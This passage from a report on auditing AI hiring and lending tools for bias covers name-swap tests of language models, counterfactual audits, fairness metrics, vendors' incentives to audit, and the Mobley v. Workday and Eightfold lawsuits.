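The researchers made a version of this mistake in an earlier draft. For each profile, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the gap between two runs on identical input. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as substantial disparity. But the range of six random draws is on average wider than the difference between two, by a factor of 2.25 if the noise is normally distributed. After they corrected the comparison, the median ratio was 0.88, so changing the name typically moved a score no more than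 rerunning the same input did.

A second test checked whether the names ranked in a consistent order. They did in four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The impact ratio fell below 0.80 in only one combination, where Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of applications with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77.

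The researchers rightly don't treat this as a finding about any deployed system, because they used 24 hiring profiles and five names per group, and a name also suggests social class. Still, the result shows why this kind of test should outlast the political argument. Olson and Savage note that the EEOC's chair has urged white men to come forward with discrimination complaints, and swapping names can detect bias against white men as easily as bias against Black women.

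### Auditing one decision at a time

Barach applies the same idea to existing records. For each person, the software calculates

shift = score − score after resetting the protected inputs to the favored group's values

and flags the decision if the reset changes it. The "applicant tracking system" in the main experiment was Barach's own model, which used sex, race and an over-40 marker, among other inputs, to predict who in a set of census records earned more than $50,000. Advancing a candidate meant predicting a high income.

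The reset changed 8% of 14,653 decisions. Ranking decisions by the size of the shift separated the changed ones from the rest with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for ranking by group membership. A reviewer who read only the 5% with the largest shifts would have found 55% of the people who lost a place because of the protected inputs. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that the reset changes, and an auditor who has both scores already knows which decisions those are.

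When Barach reversed every flagged decision, the impact ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.45 for women and from 0.39 to 0.58 for non-white people, both still well short of 0.80. The rest of the gap came through education and hours worked, which Barach had classed as merit. The reversals would have turned 0.9% of all decisions from rejections into advances and 7.1% from advances into rejections. Since the model advanced 12.8% of people, more than half of the successful candidates would have lost their places.

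Few employers would buy a screener that takes race and sex as inputs, so the auditor of a real tool has to decide which other inputs stand in for them. The reset reverses all 600 of the gap rule's rejections if the auditor lists employment gaps as a stand-in, and none if the auditor lists them as merit. The only good way to choose is to find out whether people with gaps do the job worse, which an employer has to show to establish business necessity.

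### Measures that need outcomes

**Error-rate gaps.** The most useful version for hiring compares people who deserved to pass:

gap = P(selected | would do the job well, group A) − P(selected | would do the job well, group B)

Under the gap rule, the share of qualified applicants hired differs between the two groups by 560/700 − 420/700, or 20 percentage points. This difference describes the harm better than the impact ratio does because it counts only qualified people. But to calculate it, the employer would need to know how 600 people it rejected would have performed. Some lenders get this kind of information by approving a small sample of applicants below the cut-off, since the results also improve their models. But employers rarely hire people they expect to fail. The disparate impact test doesn't require this measure at any step, so losing the doctrine would remove little formal pressure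 to calculate it.

**Calibration by group.** A tool is calibrated if the same score means the same thing in each group:

P(good outcome | score, group A) = P(good outcome | score, group B)

The gap rule passes the calibration test because 70% of the people it selects in each group do well. A calibrated rule can therefore still be worthless. If the groups' true success rates differ, an imperfect tool usually cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates across the groups.

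Calibration has the clearest commercial value in lending. If a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 6%, and borrowers from one group whom the model puts at 8% actually default at 5%, the lender is turning away customers it wants. A mortgage lender can check for this error directly. A card lender that doesn't know its customers' race will find the error only if it also shows up in data the lender has, such as region or length of credit history. Legally, calibration by group is relevant to business necessity because it bears on whether a model serves its stated purpose.

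**Validity by group.** Industrial psychologists fit an equation such as

performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

and check whether c and d are close to zero. If they are, a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. For the gap rule, b would be zero too, which is the most important finding available about it, since the rule predicts nothing for anyone.

An employer can discover this only if some of its staff have gaps. If it has always applied the rule, none do, and the equation can't be fitted. The sample may also be too small. If only 40 of the insurer's 180 adjusters were Black, a correlation of 0.25 within that group could be due to chance. This kind of evidence belongs to the business necessity defense, so without the doctrine it would lose more of its legal use than any other measure except the ratio itself.

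**Individual explanations.** For a simple scoring model, the contribution of each input to one person's score is

contribution = weight × (the person's value − a reference value)

and the largest negative contributions are the reasons for a rejection. This takes only the model and one application. All 600 people whom the gap rule rejects could receive a true explanation. None of them would learn from it that the rule rejected twice as many people from group B, or that it had nothing to do with the work.

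### Which measures would last

Individual explanations would continue in credit because ECOA's notice rules still require them. Counterfactual tests would probably spread because disparate treatment remains illegal, the tests need no data about real applicants, and Morla and colleagues put the cost of running their benchmark at under $10 per model. Developers of language models also have an engineering reason to run them, since a tool whose output changes when a name changes is unreliable in other ways too.

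Lenders would keep checking accuracy and overall calibration, because mistakes cost them money. They would have some reason to check calibration by group where they know borrowers' groups, which is mostly in mortgage lending. Employers get much weaker feedback, so validity by group would probably be checked only at large companies with industrial psychologists on staff, and error-rate gaps mainly by researchers. Whether selection rates were measured would depend mainly on state and city law.

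Without the doctrine, no federal law would require an employer to ask, as the Supreme Court asked of Duke Power in *Griggs*, whether the gap rule does anything for the business, or whether another rule would work as well and reject fewer people from group B. Employers would have no commercial reason to ask either. An employer with 50 jobs to fill still has 1,400 applicants after the screener has run, and 980 of them would do the job well. It can fill every job with good people and never notice that the screener rejected 420 other good applicants, 280 of them from group B.

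## Vendors' incentives and liability

Employers and vendors rarely lose money when a screening tool rejects good applicants, so they pay for audits for other reasons: to prepare for lawsuits, to satisfy customers who want evidence before they sign, to comply with local rules such as New York City's, and to protect their reputation. Legal defence seems to be the main reason, and sellers of audits appeal to it. *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (Borhani, 2025), an article distributed by a consultancy, starts from the legal risks that one lawsuit has exposed.

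### When an audit pays for itself

In a simple model, a company buys an audit if

cost of the audit < liability averted + profit on the sales it wins

where

liability averted = (yearly chance of a loss without the audit − yearly chance with it) × size of the loss

Suppose, using invented figures, that a yearly audit costs a vendor $100,000 and losing a discrimination suit would cost it $10 million.

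| Situation | Chance of the loss without and with the audit | Liability averted | Profit on sales won | Gain after paying for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs all enforce the doctrine | 3% and 1% | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Federal agencies stop | 1.2% and 0.4% | $80,000 | $0 | −$20,000 |
| Federal agencies stop, but a customer insists on an audit | 1.2% and 0.4% | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |

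In the second case the vendor drops the audit unless a state or a customer requires it. A state requirement would have to carry an expected penalty of more than $20,000 a year to change the vendor's mind. New York City's law probably carries a much smaller expected penalty, because the city has barely enforced it.

The vendor in the second case would still pay up to $80,000 for an audit that cut its risk by the same amount. It might drop the validity study and the search for alternatives, which are expensive, and keep a report of selection rates. The federal retreat therefore seems more likely to lead to less thorough audits than to no audits.

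Real companies don't know these probabilities. There has been little litigation over AI hiring tools, partly because many applicants don't know when an employer has used one, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Executives and their lawyers have to judge the risk from a few cases, the most prominent of which is *Mobley v. Workday*.

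### Suing the vendor instead of the employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) gives the most thorough account of Mobley's legal theory.

Workday was not hiring Mobley, and Title VII mainly regulates employers. But the statute defines an employer to include "any agent" of one, and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination have similar wording. Mobley argues that when a company lets a vendor's software screen out applicants, it delegates part of its hiring to the vendor and so makes the vendor its agent.

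In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found this theory plausible. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination and rejected his argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because he had not shown that it recruited candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). But she let the disparate impact claims continue. She wrote that Workday's software was doing more than "implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. She contrasted it with a spreadsheet program, whose maker would not be an agent of an employer that used it to sort workers by birthdate and filter out everyone over 40.

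Chang and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a timeline of the case, record most of the later rulings:

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over may join the age claim as a group, provisionally |
| July 2025 | The group includes people screened with tools from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024 |
| March 2026 | Federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, claim disparate impact |
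| May 2026 | Workday may withhold its bias tests |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law and a revised disability claim may go ahead |
| July 2026 | Workday may not appeal the ruling on age claims before the case ends |

So far Judge Lin has mostly decided which claims the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates.

The June ruling matters to other vendors because many have headquarters in California. Workday had argued that the state's discrimination law didn't cover out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. Judge Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from California. She also held that a vendor is directly liable under California law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants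 In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

### Whether software can be an agent

Chang's argument for the agent theory starts from the text of Title VII, which doesn't define "agent." In 1992 the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses an established legal term without defining it, courts should give the term its common-law meaning. At common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control.

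Control is the difficult element. An employer can't see or direct a vendor's scoring rules, so the vendor looks like an independent contractor. Chang argues that a right of control is enough under the law, even if the employer never uses it. The employer can switch a feature off, change its settings, overrule a result or end the contract.

By itself, this reply would make almost any supplier an agent, since a company can end its contract with almost any of them. Chang therefore adds a test of how much weight the vendor's output carries. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before any recruiter reads their applications, but not if it supplies a database of candidates without scoring them. If the software only recommends, the answer depends on whether recruiters really consider its recommendations or almost always follow them.

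That test gives vendors a reason to sell rankings instead of rejections and to document that customers make the final decision. Workday already says its tools don't make hiring decisions. But if recruiters never look past the first page of a ranking, the change protects the vendor legally without helping the applicants on later pages.

No appeals court has ruled on the agent theory in this case. Workday relies on a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, held that individual supervisors aren't personally liable under Title VII. Judge Lin found that the Ninth Circuit's concern about exposing individual employees to ruinous damages doesn't apply to a software company. Chang also cites decisions by the Supreme Court and several appeals courts that applied discrimination law to organizations other than the direct employer.

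### The age-discrimination collective

Under federal age discrimination law, workers who are "similarly situated" can sue together in a collective action, which each person must choose to join. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the plaintiffs met this standard because they all challenge one policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The court can decide once for everyone whether that system disadvantages people over 40, even though the applicants had different qualifications and applied to different employers.

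The standard at that stage was low, close to a test of whether the allegations were plausible. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have joined the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

Workday asked Judge Lin on November 10, 2026, to break up the collective. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it says would include millions of applicants. The court will now look at evidence, and Workday makes several points about it:

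- Three features are in dispute. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on.
- For the great majority of the people who joined, nothing shows that the AI scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

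The last point is weaker than it looks. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts will mostly describe rejections whatever the software did. To find out whether a feature made rejection more likely, someone would have to compare rejection rates among all applicants at employers that used it and at employers that did not.

The lack of age data is a much bigger problem for the plaintiffs. They don't have the pass rates of people over and under 40, which they need to calculate an adverse impact ratio. New York City's published audits don't provide these rates, because the audits aren't required to cover age.

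The law on age is also less favorable to plaintiffs than the law on race. Once the case ends, Workday can ask the Ninth Circuit to follow the two appeals courts that have ruled out age disparate impact claims by job applicants. A defendant can defeat an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity.

The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Judge Lin breaks up the collective and refuses to certify the classes, each applicant would have to sue separately, which very few could afford. Workday would then face a small fraction of the liability, and other vendors would probably lower their estimates of the risk.

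### Treating a hiring score as a consumer report

In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a vendor whose hiring platform large employers use, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and a similar California law. The FCRA is a 1970 statute that regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. The suit doesn't allege discrimination, though the applicants' lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC.

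According to *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, the applicants allege that Eightfold secretly built a file on each of them and scored their likelihood of success in the job from 0 to 5. They say it also attached labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human read the application (Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026)). If the file and score are a consumer report, applicants had a right to be told about it, authorize it and dispute mistakes in it. The plaintiffs say Eightfold did not let them do any of these things.

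Eightfold moved to dismiss the suit in April. It argues that it isn't a consumer reporting agency, because it sells software that employers use internally to analyze information applicants have provided (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). It has also said publicly that it does not "scrape social media and the like". Whether these claims are true matters, because a vendor that adds outside information and sells the result to employers looks much more like a credit bureau than one whose software only sorts the résumés an employer already has.

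Anyone harmed by a willful violation of the FCRA can claim between $100 and $1,000 in damages without proving a financial loss, so a class of a million applicants could claim at least $100 million.

A bias audit would be no defence to this claim. Eightfold could have an adverse impact ratio of 1 for every group and still owe damages for failing to notify people. If suits like this succeed, vendors will spend money on notices and on systems for correcting files, which Colorado's new act also encourages.

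### Why both suits can go on without federal agencies

In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley. The brief cited the agency's guidance on AI hiring tools, which the agency later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. Judge Lin certified the collective in May 2025, 23 days after President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact. She didn't need the EEOC's opinion, because the agent theory rests on the words of the statute.

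Workday has tried to use the federal retreat, arguing that an earlier ruling in favor of age claims by applicants had relied on deference to the EEOC, which courts no longer owe. Judge Lin held in March 2026 that the earlier ruling still stood (HR Dive).

*Mobley* still depends on disparate impact liability remaining in the statutes. If the Supreme Court struck down that liability under Title VII, the race and sex claims under that law would fail, and the other disparate impact claims would be in doubt. The Eightfold suit would not be affected.

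Private suits also depend on the lawyers who bring them. In January 2026 Judge Lin questioned whether Mobley's lawyers could represent a class, saying the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel". An EEOC investigator could have demanded the hiring records that the plaintiffs have struggled to get directly from the employers.

### How an audit can hurt its owner

An audit may not lower a company's risk, as the simple model assumes it does, if the company ignores the results. Suppose the vendor in the second row of the table finds a ratio of 0.70 and does nothing. Its yearly chance of losing $10 million rises from 1.2% to 2% because plaintiffs can show that it knew about the result. The audit then costs $180,000, including the $100,000 fee and $80,000 in extra expected liability, so a company that doesn't intend to fix problems is financially better off without an audit.

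Plaintiffs can usually demand relevant documents from the other side before trial, a process called discovery, and an audit is an obvious target. The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. Mobley's lawyers asked for the data, code and results from Workday's bias tests. They argued that privilege covers communications but not facts, and that a test run by data scientists doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer is involved.

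Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Workday in May 2026, and Judge Lin upheld the ruling in June. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a guide for defence lawyers by the law firm Houston Harbaugh, attributes the ruling to three facts: Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for the tests, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the results to any regulator. The reasoning came from an older case, under which raw data aren't privileged but a lawyer's decisions about what to compile and how to analyze it can reveal the lawyer's thinking.

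The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Judge Beeler disagreed, holding that a company doesn't lose the privilege just by mentioning outside court that it tests for bias.

Legal privilege for bias tests has limits. A company that tests routinely to comply with a regulation can't easily claim afterward that the results are legal advice. A company that tells the court its tools passed a bias test will probably have to hand over the data. Houston Harbaugh therefore advises clients to keep privileged tests separate from compliance tests, which in the model means paying for two audits.

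A company also has to decide in advance what it wants an audit for. A privileged audit lets it find and fix problems in private, but it would have to waive the privilege to use the audit in court in California, where testing counts in an employer's favor. A published audit can win customers and support a defense, but rejected applicants can also read it and might use it to sue.

The ruling is bad for buyers of hiring software. A vendor can advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret, so a customer learns almost nothing from the claim. To learn more, the customer would have to insist on seeing the results, and the vendor's lawyers would warn that sharing them could waive the privilege.

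Judge Beeler did order Workday to produce its EEO-1 workforce reports. Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring, so she considered the reports relevant to whether it knew about possible disparities (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). If the EEOC abolishes those reports, plaintiffs in later cases won't have them.

### Contracts and insurance

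Vendors and their customers divide the legal risk by contract. Under an indemnity clause, one company promises to pay the other's losses from certain claims. Software contracts also commonly cap what the vendor owes, often at a year's fees. Suppose an employer loses a $1 million suit over the vendor's screening software. If the vendor agreed to indemnify it up to a year's fees of $150,000, the employer still pays $850,000.

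A cap like this weakens the vendor's reason to audit. In the first case in the table, an audit averts $200,000 a year in expected losses. If those losses fell evenly on 50 customers instead of the vendor, an audit would save each customer $4,000 a year, so none would pay $100,000 for one alone. The vendor could buy the audit and recover the cost through its prices, but only if customers were willing to pay more for an audited product.

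The agent theory would change this by making the vendor liable to all its customers' applicants. It could therefore increase vendors' demand for audits while the federal retreat reduces demand from employers. Chang expects contracts to reallocate the liability afterward and sees no problem with that, since Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers. But a contract that passed all the liability back to employers would also pass back the incentive to test, and employers know much less about the tool. Colorado's new act limits such clauses in this sort of case.

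Contracts also determine who holds the evidence. Workday's standard agreement gives each customer ownership of its data, so the court refused to make Workday produce customers' applicant records (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some subpoenaed customers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. This is a large part of why the plaintiffs have so little data on a system that has processed more than a billion applications.

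Insurance can cover some of the remaining liability. Many employers have employment practices liability insurance, which typically pays for defending and settling discrimination claims by employees and applicants. Vendors' coverage is less clear. A vendor's employment policy is meant for claims by its own staff and applicants, and its professional liability policy is meant for claims by customers who say the product failed. Applicants rejected by a customer don't fit neatly into either group, so coverage depends on each policy's wording and exclusions. If insurers charged less to cover tested tools, vendors would have a reason to audit that didn't depend on regulators. However, insurers would need to see the results, and sharing them would carry the same risk to privilege.

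### Who chooses the auditor and the metric

The company being audited normally picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. New York City requires auditors to be independent of the tool and its vendor, but lets the client pay them. This gives auditors an incentive to choose the most favorable comparison, and clients an incentive to look for auditors who will.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, because outsiders would need to see the audits that companies commissioned but didn't publish. The indirect evidence is mixed. The favorable outside study that pymetrics paid for could be right even though researchers later found gaps among real applicants. Upstart and its monitor could each defend their preferred statistical test. Researchers found no follow-up to many of the reports that employers posted in New York in 2023. Some employers may have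 withheld a new report because they disliked the result, but others may have stopped using the tool or never got around to posting another report.

The privilege ruling makes metric shopping harder to detect. Workday's tests are privileged because lawyers chose the data, and a company that follows the same plan will have lawyers choose the groups and comparisons as well. Those choices can move an adverse impact ratio across the 0.8 threshold. A company could reduce the temptation by committing to its metrics in writing before anyone sees the data, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

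### Whether companies have changed what they do

There is very little public evidence of what vendors have done with their fairness work since April 2025. In June 2026, Workday still said that it would "rigorously test our products as part of our Responsible AI program" to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. But a company defending a discrimination suit would be expected to say this, and nobody outside Workday can check the claim.

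The court record makes the claim harder to interpret. In May 2025 the plaintiffs asked Workday for the race, sex and other group membership of the people in the data it had used to test its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists" (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Workday may have estimated people's groups, or the request may have described the wrong file. The plaintiffs also alleged that Workday failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024.

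There seems to be no published evidence that any vendor or lender has cut its fairness testing in response to the federal retreat, or continued the same tests under another name. Either could be happening, because companies have no duty to announce it and lenders' tests are confidential. Workday is a poor guide to other vendors because it is being sued, so its chance of a large loss is much higher than the model's 1.2%. Under the model, cuts would come first at vendors that nobody has sued and whose customers don't ask about bias.
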